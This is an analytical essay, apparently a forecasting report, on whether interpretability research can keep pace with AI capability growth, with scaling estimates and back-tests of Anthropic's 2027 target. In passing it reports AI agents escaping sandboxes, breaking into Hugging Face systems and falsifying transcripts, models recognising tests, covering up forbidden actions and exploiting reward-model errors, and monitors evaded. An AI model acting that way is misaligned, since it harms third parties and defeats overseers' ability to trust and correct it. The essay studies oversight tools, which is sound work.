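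Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger models, meaning that each affected a narrower set of output words. One could be used to pick JavaScript out of a mixed collection of code almost perfectly. Larger models contain more of these ready-made detectors.

But the matching neurons make up a smaller share of larger networks. In the smallest Pythia model that Dravid and colleagues tested, 517 of 3,072 neurons (17%) matched between two training runs. In a Pythia model with 32 times as many neurons, 5,178 (5%) matched. As models grew, the remaining neurons stayed unselective in language models and became even less selective in vision models. These results fit poorly with Cammarata's estimate that most neurons have one main function, although the two used different tests.

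Dravid and colleagues explain the split as a competition for limited space. The most useful features get their own neurons, while a growing number of less useful features share the rest. If that is right, common concepts get easier to find as models grow, and rare ones remain difficult. A safety question about deception might then become easier to answer even as a complete explanation of the network becomes harder to achieve.

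Developers can also train a model to be interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs. Just before the output, a layer represents the model's activations as a sum of concepts. Its developers labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with a library of over 33,000 concepts, and a separate channel carries whatever the library leaves out. Researchers can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to any output, and can amplify or suppress individual concepts.

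They compared models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of training compute. The layer slightly changed the exponents for the best model size and amount of data, but the performance penalty did not grow with scale. The interpretability scores improved with compute, as larger models predicted concepts more accurately and routed more of their output through the labelled concepts. Curves fitted to small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss to within 0.11 and closely predicted three of its four interpretability scores.

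Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so the shortfall doesn't measure the effect of the concept layer alone. The layer makes up 4% of the model at 8 billion parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect that share to fall below 1% at frontier scale.

For models built this way, δ might be zero or negative by these measures, but that doesn't show the same for models in general. The exact calculation starts from the concepts and does not explain how the earlier layers computed them. The library of 33,000 concepts is also far smaller than the billion or more that Amodei thought even a small model might contain. The researchers also trained the model to do well on measures close to the ones they report. The largest uncertainty is whether the companies with the strongest models will adopt the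 approach.

### From a scaling exponent to δ

The relationship between a concept's frequency and the dictionary it requires can be converted into a value of δ for full reverse-engineering:

1. The number of live features needed to capture a concept is inversely proportional to its frequency. If the rarest concept becomes ten times rarer, the dictionary has to be ten times as large.
2. If a model needs to see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, a model trained on ten times as much text can learn concepts that are ten times rarer.
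3. Under a common rule for dividing training compute between model size and data, the amount of text grows with the square root of compute. Ten times as much text therefore goes with 100 times as much compute.

A hundredfold rise in effective compute thus requires ten times as many features. If describing and checking each one takes the same time as before, explaining the whole model with the same total effort takes ten times as much knowledge, and

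δ = ln 10 / ln 100 = 0.5

Only the first step uses interpretability measurements, and they come from one layer of one model. The third step comes from language-model training, and developers don't always follow it. The conversion also treats better algorithms like extra compute, which is reasonable if two models with equal effective compute have learned roughly the same number of rare concepts.

Counting neurons instead of features gives a lower figure. Across the models Dravid and colleagues studied, the number of neurons increased about 50-fold while the number of parameters increased 300-fold. If parameters grow with the square root of compute, the number of neurons grows roughly as E^0.34.

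The estimate of δ should be based on the knowledge needed, rather than the compute used to train the tool. In the same example, a dictionary ten times as large that needs ten times as much data takes 100 times as much compute to train, so the exponent for training compute is 1. Using that as δ would double the estimate, even though each feature is no harder to describe.

A tool's running time can also understate the difficulty, because someone has to decide whether to trust the answer. Suppose a tool takes one hour to run and its result takes nine hours to check. If a larger model makes the tool ten times slower, the total rises from 10 to 19 hours. The total also rises to 19 hours if checking takes twice as long, but the running time stays the same. Natural language autoencoders could have this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the model writing the descriptions could draw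 conclusions that the activation doesn't contain, and a more capable model might do so more convincingly.

### Low, middle and high values

Answering a particular safety question doesn't require a description of every feature, so a δ of 0.5 is probably too high. Suppose, for illustration, that computing makes up 20% of the cost of an explanation, and that this part grows in proportion to the target's size, or roughly as E^0.5. If the expert's time doesn't change, δ is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. As models grew, computing's share of the cost would rise, and δ would rise too, unless cheaper chips kept that share down.

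Adding the 0.12 from test awareness gives 0.22. Rounding this up to 0.25 makes a small allowance for silent reasoning and longer runs, for which there is no usable exponent.

| | δ | Aim | Basis | Knowledge needed after a tenfold rise in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | Particular safety questions | Tools cost more to run, but experts need no more time | 1.3 times |
| Middle | 0.25 | Particular safety questions | The same, plus audits lost to test awareness | 1.8 times |
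| High | 0.5 | Full reverse-engineering | Dictionary size needed for rare concepts | 3.2 times |

All three values are judgements based partly on borrowed and illustrative numbers. A forecaster who expects developers to train frontier models like Steerling-8B could reasonably set the low value at zero. The high value could be too low, because it is based on the number of features and ignores their interactions. δ stays at 0.5 if each feature interacts with a fixed number of others, but if researchers had to examine every pair, the work would grow with the square of the number of features and δ would be 1.

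## Calculating whether interpretability keeps pace

Interpretability keeps pace if knowledge grows at least as fast as the amount that stronger models require. The estimates of r, η and δ, together with the growth rate of effective compute, are enough to check this.

### The keep-pace condition

Let g_E be the log growth rate of effective compute. The knowledge needed then grows at δ × g_E. In the long run, the knowledge supplied grows at r times the growth of research effort, which is g_H + η × g_E, where g_H is the contribution of people and experimental compute. The field keeps pace if

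r (g_H + η g_E) ≥ δ g_E

Dividing by g_E gives

r η + r g_H / g_E ≥ δ

The first term, r × η, is the extra knowledge that AI assistance eventually produces for each 1% rise in effective compute. The second term is the contribution of human-directed effort, which matters less when capabilities grow faster.

If r × η is larger than δ, each advance in capabilities eventually brings more understanding than it demands. Faster capability growth then doesn't open a gap in the long run. If r × η is smaller than δ, human-directed effort has to make up the difference, and it can do so only while g_E is below

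r g_H / (δ − r η)

Above that rate, a gap opens and keeps growing.

The condition works only if r and δ refer to the same unit of knowledge, which is a reasonable but untested assumption for the borrowed values.

### How fast effective compute grows

g_E is the sum of the log growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is better documented. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts its growth at fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. Cunningham and colleagues cite a longer series that shows growth of four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

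Company spending is roughly consistent with these figures. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI's compute spending triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so tripled spending would buy about 4.5 times as much compute. This is only a rough check because rental prices rose in 2026 and the spending also covers serving customers.

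Growth this fast probably can't last many years. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, the current growth rate of new chip capacity, their share would go from a quarter to all of it in about three years. The length of training runs is also approaching a practical limit. Epoch AI finds that it has grown 1.4-fold a year and expects it to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers used more chips to compensate.

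Algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, so efficiency grows about three- or fourfold a year. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate has an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher figure, based on the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. Developers who catch up can train on the outputs of stronger models, so this figure may be a poor guide to progress at the frontier. DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

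The Epoch Capabilities Index offers another check. Its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At 6.5 points per unit of ln E, that corresponds to a g_E of 2.15, or 8.6-fold annual growth in E. The conversion is crude, because fivefold annual growth in training compute should by itself add about 10 points a year, but the frontier for models without reasoning rose by only 6.

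| Case | Training compute, per year | Algorithmic efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | g_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 5-fold | 1.61 |
| Base | 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 13.5-fold | 2.60 |
| Fast | 5-fold | 10-fold | 50-fold | 3.91 |

The slow case lowers both factors because they are probably linked. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains depend on scale, so these gains would shrink if training compute grew more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research. Under that assumption, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and so halves g_E. Applied to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about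 2028, the model predicts that AI systems able to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Because the model excludes a takeoff driven by AI labour, it suits the slow case better than the fast one.

Anthropic's effective compute may already be growing faster than in the fast case. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. If index points keep their relation to effective compute, this would double the base g_E to 5.21, and effective compute would grow 182-fold a year. With training compute still growing 4.5-fold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 40-fold, which is close to the top of Epoch AI's 80% interval. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

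A year earlier, most forecasters thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), they estimated the chance that before 2029 effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions.

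### A worked example

Start with round numbers and no help from AI. Human-directed effort grows by 50% a year, so g_H is ln 1.5, or 0.41. Training compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so g_E is ln 13.5, or 2.60. With r = 1 and η = 0, the highest δ at which the field keeps pace is

0.41 / 2.60 ≈ 0.16

A model with ten times the effective compute could therefore require only about 1.4 times (10^0.16) as much knowledge. The figure for growth in effort is illustrative.

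Now add AI assistance at the top of its range, with η = 0.56. The break-even δ rises to

0.56 + 0.16 = 0.72

and a tenfold increase in effective compute could require 5.2 times as much knowledge. The first result is below the middle estimate of δ, 0.25, and the second is above even the high estimate of 0.5. Without AI assistance, interpretability would almost certainly fall behind. With as much of it as the most generous estimate allows, and r = 1, the field would pull ahead.

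The choice of g_E matters a lot in the first calculation. Without AI assistance, the break-even δ is 0.25 in the slow case and 0.10 in the fast one. The choice matters less in the second calculation, where most of the research effort grows with capabilities.

### Scenarios with the borrowed ranges

For particular safety questions, the middle values from the earlier estimates are r = 0.8, η = 0.25 and δ = 0.25. For full reverse-engineering, r and δ are both 0.5. In the table, g_H is always 0.41, and g_E is 2.60 unless otherwise stated. Coverage is the knowledge available as a share of the knowledge needed. All rows assume growth has already reached its long-run rate.

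| Scenario | Knowledge supplied, log growth | Knowledge needed, log growth | Coverage after one year, if it starts at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Particular safety questions** | | | |
| Middle values | 0.84 | 0.65 | 121% |
| No AI assistance (η = 0) | 0.32 | 0.65 | 72% |
| Strong AI assistance (η = 0.56) | 1.49 | 0.65 | 232% |
| Low return (r = 0.3) | 0.32 | 0.65 | 72% |
| Slow capability growth (g_E = 1.61) | 0.65 | 0.40 | 128% |
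| Capability growth doubles (g_E = 5.21) | 1.37 | 1.30 | 107% |
| Capability growth triples (g_E = 7.81) | 1.89 | 1.95 | 94% |
| **Full reverse-engineering** | | | |
| Middle values | 0.53 | 1.30 | 46% |
| Strong AI assistance (η = 0.56) | 0.93 | 1.30 | 69% |

With the middle values, work on particular safety questions gains a little ground. Because r × η is 0.20, slightly less than δ, the field depends on growing human-directed effort to cover the difference. That growth is enough until g_E reaches about 6.5, or 2.5 times the base rate, so the field stays just ahead if capability growth doubles but falls behind if it triples.

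Full reverse-engineering falls behind in both rows. With the middle values, researchers would have to increase human-directed effort about sevenfold every year to keep up. Even AI assistance at the strong estimate isn't enough unless the return to research is also much higher than 0.5.

These results are less certain than the table suggests. With η and δ at their middle values, work on safety questions keeps pace if r is at least 0.62, which has a 64% chance under the borrowed distribution for r. The chance falls to about 60% if η and δ also vary, with their ranges treated as independent 80% intervals. For full reverse-engineering to keep pace, r must be at least 1.23. With η and δ fixed, the chance of this is about 11% if r has a median of 0.5 and the same relative uncertainty as in the borrowed distribution.

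The 60% estimate is weakly supported, and one good measurement could change it substantially. It also doesn't account for the chance that a method fails completely on a new model.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time from the middle values for safety questions. Net growth is the log growth of knowledge supplied minus the log growth of knowledge needed. In the middle case, net growth is 0.19.

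| Input | Range | Net growth across the range | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research, r | 0.3 to 2 | −0.33 to 1.46 | 1.80 |
| Difficulty elasticity, δ | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.58 to −0.46 | 1.04 |
| Automation elasticity, η | 0.1 to 0.56 | −0.12 to 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Growth of human-directed effort | 20% to 100% a year | 0.02 to 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Growth of effective compute, g_E | 1.61 to 3.91 | 0.24 to 0.13 | 0.12 |

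The three inputs that affect the forecast most have no established estimates for interpretability. The best-documented input, g_E, affects it least because a higher g_E raises the supply of AI assistance almost as fast as it raises the difficulty. Better data on training compute would therefore improve this forecast only slightly.

That ranking holds only near the middle values. With no AI assistance, moving from the slow case to the fast one lowers net growth by 0.58, and g_E becomes one of the most important inputs. The spread for δ also includes a value meant for full reverse-engineering. Capping δ at 0.35 instead reduces its spread to 0.65, below that of η.

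Using one number for effective compute may also obscure an important difference between kinds of capability. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, mostly on tasks whose results are easy to check. Epoch AI similarly finds that several measures of capability have accelerated since reasoning models appeared, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

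If so, η could fall when capability growth rises. Suppose g_E doubles but interpretability researchers get no more help than they would have at the old rate. Their research effort would still grow at 1.06 a year and their knowledge at 0.84, but the knowledge needed would grow at 1.30. Coverage would fall by 37% in a year instead of rising by 7%.

### The starting gap

A field can grow fast enough to keep pace and still be far behind. If an explanation takes 300 expert hours but a company allows only 100 before deciding whether to deploy the model, the starting gap is threefold. Meeting the keep-pace condition exactly would keep the gap at threefold forever.

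To close the gap, knowledge has to grow faster than the knowledge needed. The time this takes is

years to close = ln(starting gap) / net growth

With the middle values for safety questions, this is ln 3 / 0.19, or about 5.7 years. With strong AI assistance, it is 1.3 years. Both figures assume that knowledge is already growing at its long-run rate, an assumption that is probably wrong for a young field.

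The middle case looks much worse if knowledge is currently growing at a continuously compounded 30% a year (an illustrative rate) and λ is 0.5. Growth takes time to rise towards its long-run rate of 0.84, and the field loses ground until growth passes 0.65. If coverage started out full, it would fall to 56% after about 3.4 years and return to full a little over eight years after the start. A threefold gap would widen to more than fivefold before it started to shrink, and would close after about 14 years instead of 5.7.

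The estimates of 5.7 and 14 years are not believable. At the base rate, effective compute would grow about 2.5 million-fold in 5.7 years and 10^16-fold in 14, and something in the calculation would surely change long before then. The useful result is the initial decline in coverage, which happens within the next few years. If knowledge is already growing at 60% a year, coverage falls by less than 2%.

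Capability research adjusts faster than interpretability research. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that its convergence has a half-life of months, because experimental compute grows so quickly. In the middle case here, AI assistance shortens the half-life for interpretability from 3.4 years to 1.3 years.

### Why timing matters

A sudden acceleration in capabilities can hurt interpretability even if r × η exceeds δ. Interpreting the newest model becomes harder as soon as developers finish training it. AI assistance improves at about the same time, but it only helps researchers make discoveries faster, and those discoveries take time to accumulate.

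Suppose knowledge and the knowledge needed are both growing at 0.65 a year when the growth of effective compute doubles. If η is 0.4, r × η is 0.32, which exceeds the δ of 0.25, so the acceleration helps in the long run. But at first, the knowledge needed grows at 1.30 while knowledge still grows at 0.65. Coverage falls to 70% of its starting level after about 13 months and recovers after about 2.3 years. By then, effective compute has grown roughly 200,000-fold, and the field would have been behind on every model that developers released in the meantime.

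Cotra argues that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. If that is a serious possibility, the long-run condition deserves little weight, because the temporary decline would cover the whole period that matters. The long-run condition becomes relevant again if limited compute or hard-to-check tasks slow AI research, as Cunningham and colleagues think they might.

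Delays in adapting tools cause a separate loss. If a tool is always ready six months after the model it was built for, the newest model will have 3.7 times the effective compute of that earlier model in the base case. With δ at 0.25, interpreting the newest model requires 38% more knowledge than interpreting the earlier one. If capability growth doubles, the same six-month delay covers a 13.5-fold increase in effective compute, and the newest model requires 92% more knowledge.

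To inform a deployment decision, the tool has to work before the company decides. A later explanation can still lead the company to withdraw or retrain the model, but by then the model may have done harm. The deadline is earlier if staff start using the model internally as soon as training ends.

How serious this is depends on which part of the work is slow. Training a natural language autoencoder needs the target model's weights, so researchers can't finish it before the target exists. The training can be quick, but checking whether its descriptions are trustworthy probably takes much longer. Researchers inside a company can begin that work on partly trained versions, and a nine-month training run would give them a fair amount of time. Outside researchers usually have to wait for the model's release, and for closed models they may never get the weights.

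To include these delays, a forecaster can compare what researchers know at the decision date with the difficulty of interpreting the model being decided on, instead of comparing two growth rates. For example, if researchers need three months to turn a discovery into a tested tool, the calculation should use what they knew three months before the decision. At the middle long-run rate, this delay lowers coverage by about 19%.

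### When the condition doesn't apply

The condition assumes that the knowledge needed keeps growing for as long as models improve, but some targets may be bounded. For example, a company might only want to know whether a model is deliberately lying, and the mechanisms for lying may eventually stop getting more complicated. Once the target stops growing, δ is zero and any steady progress is enough. If a field had a third of the knowledge it needed, and that knowledge grew at only 0.2 a year, it would reach the target in 5.5 years.

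A change of architecture could have the opposite effect, and how much it slows progress depends on what knowledge researchers lose. If a new design made half of their existing knowledge useless, part of the loss would be temporary, because in the basic equation a smaller stock of knowledge makes the next discoveries easier. With the middle values and growth at its long-run rate, the stock would recover from 50% of its expected level to 69% after one year and 89% after three.

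The new design might instead be permanently twice as hard to explain, for example because the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. The equation then has no such recovery, and with net growth of 0.19, researchers would need 3.6 years to make up the loss. If developers made a change like this every three years, interpretability would fall behind even though it met the keep-pace condition between changes.

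If a single method worked on every model, one large discovery would be enough, and interpretability knowledge would not have to keep growing with effective compute. Developers might adopt a design like Steerling-8B's, which builds labelled concepts into the model, or researchers might find a tool that improves automatically as the target model does. A forecaster would then have to estimate the chance that someone finds the method in time and that companies use it. This needs a separate estimate because it can't be derived from smooth growth rates.

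## Checking the forecast against past predictions

The keep-pace calculation depends on borrowed values and judgement calls, so a forecaster should check it against events. One way is to run the equation from an earlier date and see whether it predicts what happened next. Several prominent researchers also made public predictions about interpretability in 2025, and their record so far is a useful comparison.

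### How to back-test with little data

Forecasters call this check a back-test. They choose a past date, limit the inputs to what people knew then, and write down a probability for a stated milestone. Then they score the forecast against the outcome. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the milestone was reached and 0 if it wasn't. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the milestone isn't reached and 0.64 if it is. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

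Hindsight can spoil a back-test if the forecaster uses inputs that weren't available at the chosen date, such as a later estimate of r. It can also spoil the choice of milestone, because people forget the methods that didn't work, so it is safer to use one that somebody stated in advance.

A single milestone gives little evidence about which of two forecasting methods is better. Suppose one method gave an event a 10% chance, another gave it 30%, and it didn't happen. That outcome was only 1.3 times as likely under the first method (0.9 / 0.7), and it would take 12 such results in a row to favour the first method by 20 to 1. Forecasting a quantity, such as the success rate of an audit, gives more information, because the result also shows how far off each method was.

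### A back-test of Anthropic's target for 2027

The clearest dated milestone is in Amodei's April 2025 essay, which states Anthropic's goal of reaching "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei would also "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035), interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, like an MRI scan in medicine. But Amodei thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and worried that the field might not have 5 years.

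In the target, "by 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, and "reliably" has no stated success rate. A strict version might require auditors with interpretability tools to find more than half of a varied set of planted flaws, each in at least 90% of attempts.

A forecaster back-testing the equation on this target would start in April 2025. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for the 80,000 Hours podcast later that year, says the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. If that means from 10 people to 300, staff roughly doubled every year. Research effort did too if compute kept up. The chess estimate behind r = 0.8 was already available, and λ = 0.5 was within the range of older economic estimates. Nobody had measured how fast knowledge was growing, so the table uses two illustrative rates, both continuously compounded.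 It shows the stock of knowledge as a multiple of its April 2025 level.

| | By May 2026 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equation, if knowledge was growing at 30% a year | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Equation, if knowledge was growing at 60% a year | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Measured on one planted flaw | at least 4 | |
| Needed for 90% success on that flaw | | more than 30 |

The last two rows use the model that secretly exploits errors in reward models. AI auditors succeeded on this model less than 3% of the time with older tools and 12 to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders. If the older tools represent the state of the field in April 2025, the equation underestimated progress on this flaw by a factor of at least two. But researchers tend to publish methods that work, and similar tools helped much less across the 56 models in AuditBench, so average progress was probably slower.

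The equation would still have predicted that Anthropic would miss a strict version of the target. Even if a new method had tripled the stock of knowledge on top of the smooth growth, the stock would have risen only 5- to 8-fold by December 2026, and the target required a rise of more than 30-fold. If δ is 0.25, finding a similar flaw in the newest models would multiply the requirement by about three again. A forecast of 5% would have been reasonable. If Anthropic misses the target, that forecast would score 0.0025, and a forecast of 60% from someone who took the target at face value would score 0.36.

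This result makes the equation look better than it should, because the 3% figure comes from 2026. In April 2025 a forecaster would have known only that three of four human teams had found the same flaw, which could have made the target look close. The exercise is therefore a better test of the equation than of what a forecaster could have done with it at the time.

### Where the target stands in December 2026

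Interpretability still falls well short of the strict definition. Even on the easiest group of AuditBench models, AI auditors with tools that work on a model's internals failed in more than half of their runs. Natural language autoencoders can write false descriptions, so *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* recommends that auditors validate repeated themes independently before treating them as findings. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

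An incident in July 2026 shows another obstacle. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR's 91-page report on the incident never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability". The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

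Nobody seems to have used interpretability tools in the incident, so it doesn't show that they would have failed. OpenAI says even its ordinary monitor for written reasoning would have caught the early activity more than a day before the breach, but the monitor wasn't running. Still, interpretability can't detect most problems in practice if companies don't apply it to the models that cause them, including research models they never intend to release.

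Anthropic will almost certainly miss a strict version of the target if the deadline is 1 January 2027. If the deadline is the end of 2027, a probability of about 10% seems reasonable. That figure is a judgement that allows for another new method and for much faster research with AI assistance. A looser version has arguably been met already, because interpretability tools now regularly help researchers find and explain real problems in frontier models.

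Missing the target would be only weak evidence against Amodei's longer-range bet. Suppose the bet meant an 80% chance of success within ten years, with the same chance of a breakthrough each month until one occurs. The chance of success in the first 20 months would then be about 24%. After 20 months without success, the chance of success by April 2035 would drop only from 80% to 74%.

### The sceptical prediction

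In May 2025, a month after Amodei's essay, Nanda argued that interpretability would not reliably detect deceptive AI. One reason is that researchers can find evidence of deception but can hardly prove its absence, because they might have missed the part of the network responsible. If they could explain 99.9% of a model, they might avoid this problem by running only the explained part. But explanations are far less complete than that, even for small parts of models, and many rules that each make sense on their own could still combine to do something harmful.

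Events so far are consistent with Nanda's prediction, but also with the field succeeding a few years late, so the prediction needs a deadline before anyone can score it. Nanda and Amodei could both be right, since tools might detect most problems, such as faulty training data or a habit of flattery, and still miss deception, which a model may actively hide.

### Why two leading teams changed direction

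Since these predictions were made, two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from full reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, and Anthropic's team described a similar one in December 2026. The changes could mean that research on full reverse-engineering had low returns, that work on particular safety problems has higher returns, or that both teams think they have less time.

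Google DeepMind's reasons mostly concern the returns on research effort. Nanda and colleagues write that they were disappointed by progress on ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own. In the first six months after Anthropic's early results with sparse autoencoders, they learned little about whether the method could make any activation interpretable. They could improve its reconstruction scores but didn't know how low the error had to be. They don't rule out that ambitious goals could be achieved with more time and investment, and they don't want all such work to stop.

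Researchers also gained new opportunities as models became more capable. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that they could study how models respond to being tested only once models could recognise tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers succeeded by subtracting the difference in activations between prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user. Nanda says the field's earlier pursuit of ambitious reverse-engineering and near-complete understanding was useless for this work.

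Anthropic's reasons have more to do with need. Lindsey says the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so there are more incidents to investigate. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But returns also played a part, since it has proved hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely but feasible to translate activations into text.

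Urgency could produce such a change even if returns stayed the same. Suppose one project would yield 10 units of useful knowledge after five years and another would yield 3 units after one year. If there is a 10% chance each year that the results will come too late to matter, the long project has an expected value of 5.9 and the short one 2.7. If that chance rises to 40% a year, the long project's value falls to 0.8 and the short one's to 1.8. A team maximizing expected value would switch to the short project once the yearly chance passes about 26%.

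The two changes also shouldn't count as independent evidence. Google DeepMind's leading example of the new approach was work by Lindsey's team, and Lindsey says Anthropic's priorities shifted over the past year, after Nanda and colleagues had published their argument. Researchers in a small field read the same papers and talk to each other, so one team's disappointment can easily spread to another.

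Some researchers think the change is a mistake. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific breakthroughs, so demanding results within ten years steers people away from such breakthroughs. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related argument that if researchers compare every interpretability method with simpler methods on a practical task, only the work that wins the comparison survives, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model.

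In a forecast, a practical score can make the new approach look more productive just because the score measures what that approach aims at. But researchers on the old approach spent a long time improving a score that turned out to be a poor guide to anything they wanted. A forecaster can avoid both problems by keeping a separate measure for each approach's aim.

### The more hopeful case

Researchers at Goodfire interpret the slow years differently. Cammarata now thinks the outlook for full reverse-engineering may be far better than feared, because researchers were trying to untangle networks that weren't tangled. Cammarata trained improved versions of the image model InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, only about 2 to 4% of neurons remained unexplained, counting positive and negative activations separately.

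If Cammarata is right, a back-test on the years before 2026 would underestimate the return to full reverse-engineering, since much of the effort went into solving a problem that didn't exist. Some later results support part of this view. Tigges and colleagues' system could use descriptions of neurons in an open model to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. That would be hard to do if the descriptions were badly wrong.

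Results from practical tests are more mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without further training. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than a keyword search. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

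Chris Potts of Stanford also took a hopeful view of interpretability in August 2025, but later called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. One can therefore be optimistic about the field without believing that neurons are the right unit. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This interest shows demand for the research but is weak evidence of its promise, since a company may want it simply because there are few alternatives.

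### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test the three explanations for the changes of direction fairly directly.

| Test | Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the same model with the tools of 2023, 2024 and 2025 | The cost had almost stopped falling before the teams left | Low returns to full reverse-engineering |
| Give similar teams equal budgets to improve either general or targeted tools, then score both on new planted flaws | The targeted tools improve more | Higher returns to targeted work |
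| Ask researchers what they would study if AI capabilities stopped improving for ten years | Most would go back to full reverse-engineering | Urgency |

More than one of these results could occur. The first test has to use tools from before the changes. Once large teams leave, progress on full reverse-engineering will probably slow because fewer people work on it. A forecaster who looked only at output after 2025 could mistake this fall in effort for a low return on effort. The forecaster can use Goodfire's continued work to check, as long as they also record how many people and how much compute Goodfire uses.

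The second test should include older target models. If targeted tools do better only on recent models, the gain may come from those models' new ability to describe their own activations or recognise tests, rather than from a better choice of research goal. The survey in the third row is the test that takes the least work, but researchers may find it hard to say honestly whether they left an old project because time was short or because it wasn't working.

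### Three questions to forecast now

A prediction is easier to score if its author states the terms beforehand, as Anthropic did for one of its safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal from February 2026 to build an internal system that finds ways round Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, expressed "moderate confidence", and said that a report comparing the two sets of findings would determine whether the goal had been met. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. A numerical probability and an outside judge would have made the record more useful, but the goal's terms are much clearer than those of the interpretability target.

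A precise question can still be about the wrong thing. LessWrong's page for Nanda and colleagues' post links to a prediction market that gave it a 45% chance of ranking among the site's top fifty posts of 2025. The answer will show how much readers valued the post, but not whether its approach works. The following questions concern interpretability itself:

1. *By 31 December 2027, will access to a model's internals at least double an AI auditor's success rate on difficult planted flaws?* The test should use at least ten models whose flaws the same auditor finds in 5 to 20% of runs without that access. Natural language autoencoders have already passed a similar threshold on one model, so this question asks whether the gain generalises.
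2. *By 31 December 2028, will written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B repair at least 90% of the repairable damage from switching those neurons off?* Tigges and colleagues reached 73%. The texts and scoring should stay the same, and an outside group should reproduce the result.
3. *By 31 December 2027, will interpretability tools reliably detect most problems in a blind test?* The organisers would mix 20 models with different planted flaws and 60 models without any. The answer is yes if auditors find more than ten of the flaws in at least 90% of repeated attempts each, and report no flaws in the clean models. With 60 clean models and no false alarms, the organisers could be 95% confident that the true rate of false alarms is below 5%.

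The third question is a strict version of Amodei's target, with the later deadline. A question should be void if nobody runs the test needed to resolve it, because otherwise a low forecast might reflect only a lack of funding for the test. The organisers should also publish the full terms before anyone builds tools for them.

Interpretability researchers and experienced forecasters should answer separately, before seeing each other's estimates or the equation's. The researchers know the methods better, but they may be too optimistic about their own work or, after several disappointments, too pessimistic. In METR's 2025 survey on the acceleration of AI research, the experts' median probability was more than twice the superforecasters', and averaging the two groups' answers would have hidden that disagreement.

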